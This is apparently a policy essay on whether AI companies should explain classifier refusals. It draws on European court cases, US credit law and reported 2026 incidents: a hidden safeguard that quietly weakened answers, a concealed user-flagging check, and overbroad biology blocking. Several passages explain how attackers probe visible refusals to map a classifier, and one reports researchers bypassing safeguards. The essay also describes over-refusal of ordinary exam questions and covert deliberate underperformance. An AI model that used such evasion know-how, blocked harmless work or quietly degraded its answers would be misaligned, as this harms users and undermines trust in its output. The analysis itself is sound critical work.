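Operators have reasons to overstate the danger. If a disclosed trigger helps someone carry out an attack, the company may face a lawsuit and a scandal, while an unexplained refusal mostly hurts the user. Secrecy also hides embarrassing errors and keeps useful information from competitors. But a company with an incentive to exaggerate may still be right, especially about biological weapons. Cofone and Strandburg's argument is a reason to ask the company which trigger is easy to disguise and how an attacker would use the information, not to assume that the risk is imaginary. Operators have also made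 the gaming argument in court, where someone can ask them such questions.

### Can a classifier follow Kerckhoffs's principle?

Cryptographers have a rule against relying on a secret design. Auguste Kerckhoffs, a linguist, wrote in 1883 that a military cipher should remain safe even if the enemy captures the system. Only the key, a short secret that users can easily change, has to stay hidden. Too many people handle a design for it to stay secret, and replacing it after a leak is slow and expensive.

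Applied strictly, the principle would require a misuse classifier to work even against someone who has a copy of it. The objection is that a classifier has nothing equivalent to a cipher's key, which can be replaced so that a stolen copy doesn't help an attacker read new messages. The classifier's secret is its decision boundary, which depends on the whole design. The operator can quickly change the threshold, but lowering it also blocks more harmless requests. The operator can also retrain the classifier, but a new version trained on the same rules and similar examples will tend to make similar mistakes, so a disguise that fooled the old version may well fool the new one.

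The closest equivalent to a secret key would be a different random threshold for each account, but this would mean treating identical questions differently. Identity checks are a better substitute in one respect, because they don't depend on a secret.

Kerckhoffs's principle is still useful as a standard for testing. It requires designers to assume that the enemy will get the design, but not to publish it. OpenAI came close to this standard with GPT-6 Astra, whose outside testers could see which stage had blocked them. Their failure to find a severe jailbreak is better evidence of safety than the same result from testers who had to guess. An operator can estimate how much of its protection depends on secrecy by comparing the outside testers' results with those of better-informed internal testers, and adjust its openness accordingly.

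### Where a secret rule holds up

Keeping a detection rule secret helps most when the trigger is easy to disguise. Suppose a criminal group's software always sends its requests with the same odd spacing. An operator that has noticed this can find every account the group uses, but would lose that ability at once if it told the group. Ordinary people don't produce that spacing, so secrecy deprives almost no legitimate users of an explanation they need.

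Biology questions are the opposite case on the second point. Thousands of students and researchers ask questions similar to a weapon-maker's, and if they can't tell which ones the classifier blocks, they will misjudge it as Ghalme and colleagues describe. Some will give up on questions it would have allowed, and others will reword a good question into one it blocks.

The secret also has to last long enough to be worth keeping. If a rule works for L days before attackers discover it, and the operator needs R days to replace it, it works for L/(L + R) of the time. The spacing rule might last six months and take a week to replace, so it would work 96% of the time. If attackers can map a classifier's boundary in two days and retraining takes a month, a classifier that depends on secrecy alone works only 6% of the time. Visible decisions shorten L because attackers can send test requests and see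 which ones are refused. The operator can lengthen L by acting on the secret rarely or after a delay, for instance by closing all of the group's accounts together instead of blocking each request.

Secrets also leak through the people who work with them. The $10,000 threshold could not have stayed secret, because every bank teller had to apply it. In the audit of the seizures, passages on how investigators established structuring are blacked out and marked as a risk of helping people to circumvent the law. But the table that follows was left readable, and it lists cash transactions of between $9,000 and $10,000, transactions on consecutive days and several transactions on one day, with the percentage of cases in which each appeared.

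## Do courts accept that giving reasons would help evaders?

The Dutch state and Uber both argued in court that people could evade their fraud checks if they knew how the checks worked. The state lost in 2020 and Uber in 2023. X, formerly Twitter, lost in 2024 over a restriction it had placed on a user without telling him. In 2025 the EU's highest court ruled that a trade secret does not automatically excuse a credit agency from explaining a score. X relied mainly on its size and the credit agency on trade secrets, so only the first two cases directly test the argument about evasion. None of the four rulings required an operator to publish its detection model.

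### A fraud model that the judges couldn't see

SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie) was a Dutch government system for finding people who might be committing benefit, tax or labour-law fraud. It linked records from several public bodies, and the law allowed it to use 17 categories of data, including work, housing, debts and education. According to the state, a risk model gave points for each warning sign, with more points for rarer signs. Anyone who reached a preset threshold was a potential hit. Analysts then decided who deserved investigation and filed risk reports, which could stay on a register for two years. The law didn't require anyone to tell the people named in the reports.

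Several civil rights groups sued the state, and a trade union federation joined them. The state refused to disclose the model or its warning signs, even to the court, arguing that citizens could then adjust their conduct. The Hague District Court (2020) therefore couldn't check the state's claim that SyRI was a simple decision tree.

Some of those adjustments would have been harmless or even welcome. One warning sign the state revealed was a person claiming benefits as a single householder but a healthcare allowance for married couples. A claimant who learned of that check might withdraw the false claim. An earlier Dutch project had compared claimants' water use with the living situation they declared. Someone who had secretly moved in with a partner could beat that check by running the taps in the empty flat. The state had a much stronger case for hiding a sign like water use, but it asked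 the court to let it keep the whole model secret.

The court didn't deny that people might adapt, and it agreed that the state had a pressing need to fight fraud, but it held that the SyRI law violated the right to private life under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. People couldn't defend themselves against a risk report whose basis they didn't know. The state had used SyRI only in "problem districts", and no outsider could check whether the model was treating poverty or an immigrant background as a sign of fraud. No independent body reviewed projects before they started. The court objected that people had neither insight into the model nor "further legal safeguards to compensate for this lack of insight".

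That wording could still allow a secret model if other safeguards protected the people it was used to assess. The court also refused to order the state to hand over the models from two past projects. It said the claimants could ask for them in an administrative court, and that the state didn't have to disclose a model just because the law behind it was invalid. The government did not appeal, according to Privacy First, one of the groups that sued.

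### The drivers Uber removed for fraud

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company may still make such decisions if a contract requires them or the person has agreed, but it must then let the person reach a human, give their side and contest the result. A law can also authorise such decisions. Under Article 15, the person can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved".

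Four Uber drivers used these rights after the company closed their accounts for alleged fraud. According to *Uber judgment*, a summary of the case by the law firm BDK Advokati, software applied dozens of rules to detect fraud, and two members of Uber's risk team were supposed to make the final decision. Uber gave three of the drivers no specifics about the alleged fraud. When they asked how the system worked, Uber replied that its anti-fraud processes were trade secrets and that disclosing them could help people get around them.

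In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled for those three drivers. According to the barristers' chambers Fountain Court, it found that the human reviews were little more than a "purely symbolic act", so the decisions counted as fully automated. The fourth driver lost because Uber had explained what behaviour it objected to and held a personal interview before closing the account, which made real human involvement plausible.

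The court held that withholding everything was neither necessary nor proportionate, because Uber could protect its secrets by giving only some of the information. Uber had to reveal the factors it considered and their relative weight "at an aggregate level", according to Metikoš (2023) in the Dutch case note *Leg het me nog één keer uit*. In a linked case against Ola, another ride company, the court said that the information must be complete enough for people to understand the reasons for a decision. Uber might therefore have to tell a driver, for example, that cancelled trips had counted heavily against them, without saying how many cancellations would trigger the software.

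The ruling is weaker evidence against the evasion argument than it looks. BDK Advokati notes that Uber never argued that a complete refusal was proportionate. A company that explained most of a decision and withheld only one signal that fraudsters could easily disguise would have a much stronger argument, which the court didn't have to rule on.

In October 2023 a court ordered Uber to pay €584,000 in penalties for its delay in complying, plus €4,000 for each further day, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023).

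The court also decided that the right to information about a system's logic applies only to fully automated decisions. Metikoš criticises this because an algorithm can play a crucial part in a decision that a human formally makes, and points out that Austria's data protection authority had read the same article more broadly in 2020. Under the Amsterdam court's reading, a company that adds a genuine human reviewer no longer has to give this particular explanation. Human review may be a fair substitute if the reviewer talks to the person first, as Uber did with the fourth driver, but it is a poor one if the reviewer only reads the file.

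Making decisions without human review can cost a company far more than refusing to explain them. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824.99 million. Just Auto reports that between 2018 and 2022 Uber's software suspended drivers over suspected fraud and permanently removed others over low ratings, with no human review. The authority also found that Uber hadn't properly told drivers that these decisions were automated. Uber says it abandoned the practices years ago, and it has appealed.

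### A €10 phone contract

In the Court of Justice case *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company had refused a customer known as CK a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy enough. When she asked for an explanation, the agency sent her a score that showed very good credit standing and said it had given certain data about her equal weight. It claimed that a trade secret excused it from saying more.

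An Austrian court ruled in her favour in 2019, but she had to go to court again to enforce the decision. An expert appointed by the second court thought she should receive the mathematical formula, her value for each factor and the ranges of data that produced the same value. To let her check this, the agency would also have to give her a list of scores from the six months before and after hers.

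The Court of Justice instead held that CK had a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, in a form she could understand. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would meet that standard. The explanation CK received was easy to understand but didn't match the decision. Because the explanation must cover what was "actually applied", an operator can't satisfy the duty with a plausible reason that played no part in the result.

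The court suggested it might be enough to tell a person how far different data would have changed the outcome. This is close to a counterfactual explanation, the kind that most helps someone copy or evade a classifier. Such an explanation is fairly safe for credit scores, because an applicant can't easily change her age or past addresses, but someone probing a misuse classifier can change a request in seconds. However, the court offered this only as one explanation the Austrian judges could accept, so an operator could choose another.

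If an operator believes that an explanation would reveal a trade secret or other people's data, it must give the information to the regulator or a court, which must then decide case by case how much the person may see. The Court of Justice therefore rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied people access when a business secret was at risk.

Britain's financial ombudsman reviews banks' evidence in much the same way. CK's case shows an advantage of this method. She couldn't prove the agency's explanation was false, but a reviewer with access to the real calculation could check the explanation against it.

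The court didn't mention evasion in its ruling. To protect a detection rule, an operator would probably have to present it as a trade secret, as Uber did, and show that it has commercial value because it is secret. National laws can also restrict the right to an explanation, but only as far as necessary and proportionate.

### A restriction that X didn't mention

In October 2023 Danny Mekić, a Dutch legal academic and privacy campaigner, posted a link on X to a news story about criticism of an EU plan to scan private messages for child abuse material. X's automated system connected the post with possible child sexual exploitation and restricted his whole account. X stopped suggesting his name when people typed it, and his posts disappeared from search results and from the timelines of people who didn't follow him.

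Other users, not X, told him about the restriction within two days of the post. He wrote to X and received a standard reply saying that a specialist "may get back to you in select cases". In January 2024, after he had sued, X's lawyer told him which post had caused the restriction and said that X had since found nothing wrong with the post.

Article 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act applies to hosting services, which store information that users provide. A service must give a user "clear and specific" reasons when it imposes certain restrictions because it considers the user's content illegal or against its terms. These restrictions include hiding or demoting a post, suspending all or part of the service and closing an account. The reasons must be "as accurate and specific as reasonably possible in the circumstances" and give the user enough information to challenge the decision.

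The Court of Amsterdam (2024) found that X had broken this duty. The standard reply didn't disclose the restriction, and the lawyer's letter didn't explain its extent or how to contest it. X argued that it handles too many posts to be expected to send such explanations. The court replied that the act places additional transparency duties on large platforms, and that X had given no evidence that the duty was disproportionate. X didn't argue that explanations would help people who share abuse material, although its system was built to find them.

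Mekić won little under Article 17. The court dismissed his request for an order to explain because the reasons had already come out during the case. It told X to give him a proper contact point and awarded him $1.87, the subscription fee for the period of the restriction. Leerssen (2024), in *The DSA’s first shadow banning case*, calls this the first award of damages under the act, but the court based the sum on breach of contract. X complained that it could not appeal because Mekić had used the European small claims procedure.

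Restricting an account without telling its owner is known as shadow banning, and platforms use it because an abuser who doesn't notice has no reason to open a new account. Techdirt objects that the ruling makes websites explain their restrictions to trolls and in effect outlaws shadow bans on malicious users. The objection has some force because Article 17 has no general exception for people who might use the reasons to evade detection, though it does exempt deceptive commercial content sent in bulk, which covers a lot of spam. But Mekić discovered his restriction almost at once. Other people can notice a shadow ban and tell the user, so an isolated spammer may take longer to find out than an organised group would.

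### How much do European operators have to reveal?

The legal duties can be set against the levels of disclosure available to the operator of a misuse classifier.

| Level of disclosure | What European law has required |
|---|---|
| The fact that something was done | Article 17 requires it, along with the type of restriction |
| The written rule | Article 17 requires the operator to cite the rule and explain why the content breaks it |
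| What triggered the decision | Article 17 requires the facts and circumstances; Uber had to name the factors it used |
| The score and threshold | Uber had to give the rough weight of its factors; the Court of Justice suggested saying how different data would change a result |
| The model itself | The Court of Justice said that operators need not disclose the full algorithm; the court in The Hague refused to order it |

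European law therefore requires quite a lot of detail about the individual case and much less about the system. This protects operators only partly, because a fraudulent driver who learns which factor exposed him can avoid it when he returns under a new name.

None of the four courts heard evidence on how much evasion an explanation would cause. The cases concerned financial fraud, credit and a mistaken restriction on a post, so the judges never had to weigh the harm of wrongly refusing a request against the risk of helping with a biological weapon. A proportionality test should allow more secrecy when the possible harm is that large. The operator would still have to show which detail is dangerous, and a refusal to say anything would probably fail again.

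### Reasons without a threshold in American credit law

For decades, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act has required US lenders that refuse an application to state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. The duty applies whether a person or a machine made the decision. Under the regulation that implements the act, a lender can't just tell applicants that they failed to reach a qualifying score. But it doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against someone, so it can write "length of residence" without saying how many years would have been enough. According to the official commentary, giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

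This reveals less than a counterfactual, because the applicant learns where the problem is but not how far they are from approval. The government's sample notice also includes reasons such as "unable to verify income". An honest applicant given that reason can send better documents, while a forger still doesn't know which figure to correct.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau told lenders in 2022 that they must give specific reasons even if they use complex algorithms that they don't understand. The Bureau has since become less active in enforcement, and in 2025 it dropped many of its pending cases against financial firms. Applicants can still sue a lender themselves, so the duty doesn't depend entirely on the agency. But the duty covers only credit, so an AI company that blocks a question or closes an account owes the user no notice under this law.

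### Do the European duties cover an AI assistant?

None of the four rulings is about an AI assistant, so applying them to one takes some guesswork. Under the GDPR, much depends on how serious the decision is. The test in European guidelines quoted in the SyRI judgment is whether a decision significantly affects a person's circumstances, behaviour or choices, has a lasting effect, or leads to exclusion or discrimination. One blocked question about venom would rarely qualify, because the toxicologist can look elsewhere. An automatic ban on a developer whose business depends on the model is much closer to what happened to the Uber drivers. A virologist whose work an assistant blocks every day falls between the two. The sum involved doesn't have to be large, since CK's phone contract was worth only €10 a month.

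Under the Amsterdam court's reading, users would have no right to an explanation of the system's logic if an employee genuinely reviews a ban before it takes effect. They could still ask for a copy of their personal data, which may include notes the company has attached to their account.

Article 17 of the Digital Services Act applies only to hosting services. An assistant that stores users' conversations and files does some hosting, and a company that lets users publish their own chatbots does more. If an assistant counts as a hosting service, the company would have to give reasons for closing an account over what the user wrote. A single refusal fits the article less well, because it doesn't hide anything the user has posted. Moving an account to a weaker model for weeks might count as a partial suspension of the service, even if the user never noticed.

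The European Commission can designate a service with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU as a very large online platform or search engine, which brings further duties such as risk assessments and independent audits. Designating a chatbot would not settle whether Article 17 applies to it, because that article covers hosting services of any size and a search engine isn't necessarily a hosting service.

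Paying customers may have a simpler argument. X's terms allowed it to withdraw paid features at any time and for any reason, and the Court of Amsterdam held that this was unfair to a consumer. The court said that detecting child abuse material was a good reason to intervene, but that it couldn't justify restricting an account that had shared none. X had therefore broken its contract with Mekić by restricting the account over a false positive. If an AI company secretly passed a European subscriber's harmless requests to a weaker model, the subscriber could try the same claim, without having to show that the assistant is a hosting service or that the decision was significant. The damages might be as small as Mekić's, but the company would have to tell the court what it had done and why.

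## What happened when an AI company hid a safeguard from its users?

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with four new kinds of safeguard. Three covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (training another model on Claude's answers). Anthropic passed requests on these topics to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 and told the user. The fourth covered the development of frontier (the most capable) language models. Fable 5 would still answer those requests, but less well, and Anthropic would not tell the user.

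The company disclosed the safeguard on page 13 of a 319-page system card, but kept individual decisions to apply it secret. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the original wording, which names three methods. Anthropic could modify the user's prompt before it reached the model, use steering vectors (sets of numbers added to the model's internal activations to push its behaviour in some direction), or use parameter-efficient fine-tuning (training a small number of parameters to change the model's behaviour). The company expected to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. Its examples of affected work were building pretraining pipelines, distributed training infrastructure and chips for machine learning.

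Researchers began to protest within hours. Anthropic backed down late on Wednesday, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. It apologised and promised that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8 every time, and that developers would get a reason for each refusal. On Thursday it rewrote the system card to match. The hidden version of the safeguard ran for a few days at most, too short for outsiders to learn much about how well it worked.

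### Why a hidden classifier can be narrower

Anthropic reversed its original choice and defended it in the same statement. "Visible safeguards can be probed, so they have to be robust," it wrote. It said that making them robust takes time, whereas it could release a narrower hidden safeguard quickly.

A visible safeguard has to block more than a hidden one because users who see a flag can reword their requests. Suppose a classifier scores requests from 0 to 1, and everything the company wants to stop scores above 0.80 when the user writes plainly. A determined user can lower the score by 0.15 through rewording and still get a useful answer. If users see every flag, the determined ones will keep rewording until something passes, so the company has to block everything above 0.65. If they don't know about the flag, they have no reason to reword, and a threshold of 0.80 is enough. Showing the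 decisions therefore means also blocking the harmless requests that score between 0.65 and 0.80. A bank that publishes its credit threshold sets it higher for the same reason.

Fable 5's visible cybersecurity safeguards had a margin of this kind, which soon grew. On 12 June the US government put export controls on the model after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed its safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic suspended the model for all users until 1 July. In Anthropic's view, the researchers had only got into the safety margin, since weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. It still trained a new classifier that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time, and acknowledged that the new classifier also flags more harmless coding and debugging.

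In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepted Anthropic's logic that visibly downgrading flagged requests gives everyone "an oracle on what does and does not hit your classifier", so a company that does this needs a much broader classifier to compensate.

The people Anthropic most wanted to stop were also the best placed to notice a hidden safeguard. Mowshowitz reports that the company described its main target as foreign adversaries, and a rival lab has the staff and test tasks to measure a model's performance. If Fable 5 normally solved 80% of a certain kind of programming task and the weakened version solved 50%, the lab could tell which version it was using after 25 tasks, with about a 5% chance of error either way. A student who asked one question could not tell. With a visible fallback, the lab would need only one task, so hiding the decision would help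 by making probing about 25 times slower in this example. But if Anthropic weakened the answers more, to hold the lab back further, the lab would notice sooner.

Anthropic's claim that the hidden safeguard had very few false positives is also hard to assess. The 0.03% estimate covered all affected traffic, including correct flags, and users couldn't report mistaken flags they didn't know about.

### Wrong results and doubtful answers

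A refusal slows a researcher down, but a secretly weakened answer can give her a wrong result. Suppose she asks Fable 5 to write code for a new training method, and the safeguard makes the code slightly worse. The method performs badly, so she concludes that her idea was wrong. She might check her own reasoning for weeks without suspecting that the code was the problem.

Critics also worried about how a hidden safeguard would affect academics who measure what models can do. It would lower some of a model's scores without showing testers which answers to exclude. Testers could handle the visible safeguards much more easily. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, the testing firm Vals AI published two sets of scores for Fable 5, one that included Opus 4.8's fallback answers and one that counted every refusal as a failure.

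Deliberately weakening a model can also have unintended effects. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that early prototypes of the hidden safeguard made the model's reasoning fail repeatedly, with signs of apparent distress. The company says the launched version did not show more of those signs than the unrestricted model.

Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on open models, wrote in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* that he could not trust Fable 5 in his own field. He called a model that becomes less intelligent without notifying him "categorically misaligned". He also asked why Anthropic didn't openly downgrade AI research requests with a classifier, as it did in the other areas. Anthropic announced the next day that it would do so. Lambert praised the quick change but said it did not fully restore trust.

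The distrust could spread far beyond the requests that the safeguard affected, because everyone who read the system card knew that Anthropic might weaken some answers, but nobody could tell which. Mowshowitz compared a hidden safeguard that affects 0.03% of requests with a visible one that affects 0.3%. In a million requests, the hidden one would weaken 300 answers and the visible one would reroute 3,000. But if the hidden safeguard made users worry about 3% of their requests, they would doubt 30,000 answers, nearly all of them unaffected. Mowshowitz thought this much worse than 3,000 visible downgrades, since those users would at least know that Opus 4.8 had answered.

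The 3% and the 0.3% are guesses, but many people on social media were already insisting that the true rate must be well above 0.03%. Anthropic couldn't easily prove them wrong, because a user who got a poor answer couldn't tell a hidden intervention from an ordinary mistake by the model.

### Was the restriction itself reasonable?

Some critics objected to the restriction itself, whether or not users could see it. Willison welcomed the reversal but wanted Anthropic to drop this category of refusals entirely. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quotes other critics. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same, which would increase the imbalance of power. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, thought the policy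 strengthened the argument that AI labs use safety to justify monopolistic behaviour.

Anthropic justifies the restriction by arguing that its model could help other developers build equally dangerous systems without equivalent safeguards. It admits that it is uncertain how severe this risk is. Its terms already forbid using Claude to develop competing models, but the developers it worries about most are also the most willing to break those terms. Mowshowitz adds that banning individual accounts is almost useless against foreign adversaries, and that a company may legitimately refuse to help competitors build a rival product.

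These are reasons to withhold help, but a visible fallback also withholds it. Hiding the decision has two additional benefits: it slows probing and allows a narrower classifier. Only those two benefits can be weighed against the harm to researchers and to trust.

Mowshowitz also argues in Anthropic's defence that every AI company already uses training to limit its models in ways that users can't see. Users don't get a notice each time a model avoids a violent scene because it was trained to. But training changes the model for everyone, so people who test it are testing the same thing that other users get. The hidden safeguard would have weakened the model only for selected requests, so a researcher whose tests went well could still have got a weakened answer the next day.

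### The price of visible safeguards

When Anthropic made the hidden safeguard visible, it warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers. Its other visible safeguards had already produced some. The day after the launch, Understanding AI's writer asked Fable 5 "What is protein?" and the system downgraded the request to Opus 4.8. Andrej Karpathy, a prominent researcher who had just joined Anthropic, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

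A small outside test, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, measured the classifier's false positives. The tester took 120 questions, the first 15 in each of eight subjects, from MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice exam questions. A script sent each question to Fable 5 in a separate session and asked for only the letter of the answer. It then sent the same questions to Opus 4.8, which answered all of them.

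| Subject | Questions Fable 5's safeguards blocked |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 of 15 |
| Virology | 11 of 15 |
| College chemistry | 9 of 15 |
| College medicine | 8 of 15 |
| Computer security | 0 of 15 |
| High-school mathematics | 0 of 15 |
| Philosophy | 0 of 15 |
| Econometrics | 0 of 15 |

The safeguards blocked 43 of the 120 questions (36%), including one about natural selection in giraffes and one about which senses depend on chemicals.

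The 36% figure depends on the choice of subjects. All 43 blocks came from the 60 questions on biology, chemistry, medicine and virology, so a test with a larger share of philosophy questions would have given a lower figure. The result doesn't contradict Anthropic's estimate that the safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions, because most sessions have nothing to do with biology. The tester emphasises that the classifier blocked school biology more often than virology, but with 15 questions in each subject, the gap could be due to chance.

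The result also shows only how the classifier behaved at the time of the test, because Anthropic can change the classifier without changing the model. The question about protein got a normal answer by the time Understanding AI published its article. And the test ran through Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, which returned an error about an apparent breach of the usage policy instead of passing the question to Opus 4.8.

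The classifier was probably working roughly as designed when it blocked the tester's biology questions, though the tester treats this as a misfire. Anthropic later wrote that it had intentionally launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked.

This test was possible only because the decisions were visible, which let the script count blocks by looking for the error message. If Anthropic had quietly weakened the answers instead, the tester would have received 120 answer letters and no sign of a safeguard. Some might have been wrong, but Fable 5 also gets some exam questions wrong without interference.

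Other testers used the visible fallbacks in the same way. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis recorded a fallback on roughly 8% of the tasks in its main index, mostly on science questions. Omar, Barash and colleagues entered 500 common health questions into Fable 5 in its first four days and coded each response as answered or rerouted. Vals AI reported refusals on nearly 100% of its biology and cybersecurity questions. The small test found none in computer security, but its MMLU questions ask about concepts, and the classifier may react mainly to code and practical tasks.

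### How Anthropic narrowed the biology classifier

On 7 August Anthropic announced the update that cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in its own testing. It had launched Fable 5 with a very broad classifier because making the classifier more precise first would have delayed the release by weeks or months.

The company then spent several weeks rewriting the classifier's constitution to describe the harmless uses in detail, and asked experts inside and outside the company for comments. After retraining the classifier, the company checked that harmful and dual-use research still generally triggered it.

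After the update, Fable 5 could help people interpret lab results, understand symptoms and study biology, and give doctors more support with clinical work. It still passed questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model, by then Opus 5, so it remained unsuitable for professional biology research and drug development. Anthropic gave the example of captopril, a blood-pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating toxic parts of snake venom. A toxicologist doing similar work would gain little from the update.

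The 85% is the reduction in the number of biology requests that fell back. If 100 biology requests fell back before the update, about 15 of them would do so afterwards, and some of those 15 would still be harmless. The figure doesn't measure how much more accurate the classifier became, because it doesn't count the dangerous requests that the new version lets through. Outsiders could check part of the improvement by running the 120 exam questions again.

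Users could see the biology decisions before and after the update, so visibility can't have caused the 85% of fallbacks that the update removed. The classifier was so broad at launch mainly because Anthropic released the model before it had learned to separate school biology from weapons research. Visibility may account for some of the remaining breadth, but nobody can say how much because there was never a hidden biology classifier for comparison.

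The safeguard for frontier model development also seems to have improved. By September 2026 Anthropic counted it among the categories with the lowest false positive rates, though the company defines false positives narrowly. Anthropic had hidden this safeguard three months earlier, partly to avoid false positives, but the company no longer seems to need secrecy to keep them comparatively rare.

### Three months of hidden code

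Anthropic announced the Fable 5 safeguard itself, so we can't tell from that episode how long such a measure would have stayed secret. A hidden check in Claude Code, its coding tool, is more informative. The Decoder's *Hidden code in Claude Code secretly flagged Chinese users* reports that the check had been there since version 2.1.91, released on 2 April 2026. The release notes didn't mention it.

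The check tested whether the computer's clock was set to a Chinese time zone. It also compared the web address that the user's requests went through with a list of 147 entries, including the domains of Chinese companies and AI labs, according to 杨 (2026), in *Anthropic 回应 Claude Code 暗藏代码检测中国用户*. Claude Code then hid the result in the instructions it sent to the model with every request. If the time zone was Chinese, it wrote the date with slashes instead of hyphens. If the address matched the list, it replaced the apostrophe in "Today's date is" with one of three nearly identical characters, depending on the kind of match. Users were unlikely to notice these changes, but Anthropic could read them immediately.

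A Reddit user took the program apart and published how the code worked at the end of June, about three months after its release. Thariq Shihipar, who works on Claude Code, replied that it was an experiment against unauthorised resellers and distillation. He said the team had since introduced stronger protections and had "been meaning to take this down for a while". The company scheduled the code's removal for the 2 July release.

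Someone revealed the check publicly after three months. The resellers and labs it was looking for could have found it earlier and kept quiet, since they had more reason than anyone to examine the program. Once they knew about it, they could avoid half of it by changing a clock setting. The person who exposed the check similarly objected that skilled attackers could bypass it easily.

The Claude Code case is only a rough guide to how long the Fable 5 safeguard could have stayed hidden. Claude Code runs on the user's computer, where anyone can inspect it, while Fable 5's safeguards run on Anthropic's servers. Outsiders would have to compare many answers or hear from an employee to discover a hidden safeguard there, which could take longer.

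If Shihipar is right about the stronger protections, Anthropic lost little security when the check became public. The damage to trust was greater. Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, banned its employees from using Claude Code from 10 July, citing "back-door risks" (Stan, 2026, *Alibaba bans Claude Code over hidden Chinese user tracking*). Anthropic had already accused Alibaba of copying its models on a large scale. The Chinese authorities then warned of security risks in older versions of the tool. Anthropic replied that it had never authorised anyone in China to use Claude Code (Chow, 2026, *Anthropic hits back after China warns of Claude Code ‘backdoor’ risks*). That explains why it wanted to identify those users, but not why it hid the check from everyone else who installed the program.

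## What do AI companies tell users they block, ban or report?

Anthropic and OpenAI usually tell users when they block a request, but they explain less as the consequences get more serious. When Anthropic refuses a developer's request, it normally tells the developer the policy area at once. A banned user may get only a two-word label, and OpenAI may not tell someone that it has reported them to the police.

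### What comes with a refusal

When Anthropic refuses a developer's request, it names one of five policy areas and adds a sentence of explanation. If no area fits, it leaves both fields empty and tells developers that it won't supply a reason later.

On the scale of disclosure, the category is at the "policy area" level. A request can have seven outcomes, including "allowed" and "no category", so each answer gives users at most 2.8 bits of information. In Anthropic's published example, the explanation does little more than restate the category. Users whose refusal has no category learn the least, because they can't tell whether the code, the chemistry or something else triggered it.

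Anthropic gives much more guidance on attempts to extract a model's reasoning than on the other four areas. It lists the kinds of prompt that commonly trigger the classifier for these attempts, such as an instruction to fill in a scratchpad before answering. It also reminds developers that the wording may be in a tool description rather than the user's message, and suggests asking for a summary of the reasoning instead. This comes close to naming the trigger, although Anthropic publishes it for everyone rather than attaching it to a particular refusal. Suggesting a summary is safe only if summaries are much less useful than the full reasoning to someone copying the model, but Javaheri and colleagues found them about as useful.

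The timing of a refusal can reveal more than the category does. Many applications show an answer word by word as the model writes it, and Anthropic's classifiers can stop the answer partway. Anthropic tells developers to discard the unfinished text, but they have already received it and can guess that the last few lines were related to the refusal.

Fallbacks are visible too, though a developer can miss them. After a fallback, Anthropic can send the rest of the conversation straight to the substitute model for about an hour, which avoids paying for attempts that the first model would probably refuse again. These later answers include the name of the model that wrote them, but not the marker that indicates a fallback. If the toxicologist deletes her sentence on purification and continues the same conversation, she may still get the weaker model and could wrongly conclude that the sentence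 wasn't the problem. An attacker who knows how this works can avoid it by starting a new conversation.

OpenAI's notices about extra checks reveal less about the individual request but come with more advice. For cybersecurity, OpenAI suggests asking for a defensive outcome and omitting exploit details that the task doesn't need. For biology, it suggests focusing on safety or analysis and omitting procedures. This advice is a counterfactual explanation given to every user, since it implies that the request might have passed without the procedure. It helps an attacker little, because following it removes the part they wanted, and it helps the toxicologist just as little if she needs the procedure for her work. OpenAI also warns that rewording a request doesn't change whether OpenAI allows it.

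### When requests add up

A restriction on an account is harder to explain than a refusal, because it may result from weeks of requests. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Cybersecurity checks*, the company may temporarily withdraw a developer's access to its most cyber-capable models when suspicious activity passes certain thresholds, which the guide doesn't specify. The developer's requests then return an error labelled "cyber_policy", which identifies the policy area but not the requests that led to the restriction.

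Developers who think a cybersecurity restriction is a mistake can ask OpenAI to restore access before "the 7-day period ends", so the restriction apparently lasts a week. Under OpenAI's rules for GPT-5, which mainly concern biology and chemistry, a developer usually has a week after a warning email to fix the problem before losing access. A developer flagged over cybersecurity may have to fix it after losing access.

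If OpenAI has agreed not to retain an organisation's data, it can return an error for a single suspicious request, presumably because it has less history to judge. This helps an honest developer see which request caused the trouble, but it also helps an attacker learn which attempts the classifier flags. An error that follows many suspicious requests reveals little about any one of them. The privacy setting therefore makes the classifier easier to probe, although the same error can also mean that the whole account has passed a threshold.

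Even if a developer has 10,000 customers, one of them can cause all the flags. OpenAI recommends that developers attach a "safety identifier" to every request, a stable code for each end user, such as a scrambled email address. This lets OpenAI suspend a single user suspected of cyber abuse, after human review and warnings. If requests lack identifiers, OpenAI may suspend the developer's whole organisation, so customers who did nothing wrong would lose access too.

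The customer depends on the developer for an explanation. OpenAI lets developers route its warnings to their own support staff, who can ask the customer what happened. But OpenAI can't currently unblock an identifier that was blocked for a high-confidence violation of the GPT-5 rules. The developer could in principle give an innocent customer a new identifier. However, OpenAI asks developers to stop blocked users from opening new accounts, and developers can lose their own access after repeated violations, so few would want to take that risk based only on what a customer tells them.

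### The rerouting of February 2026

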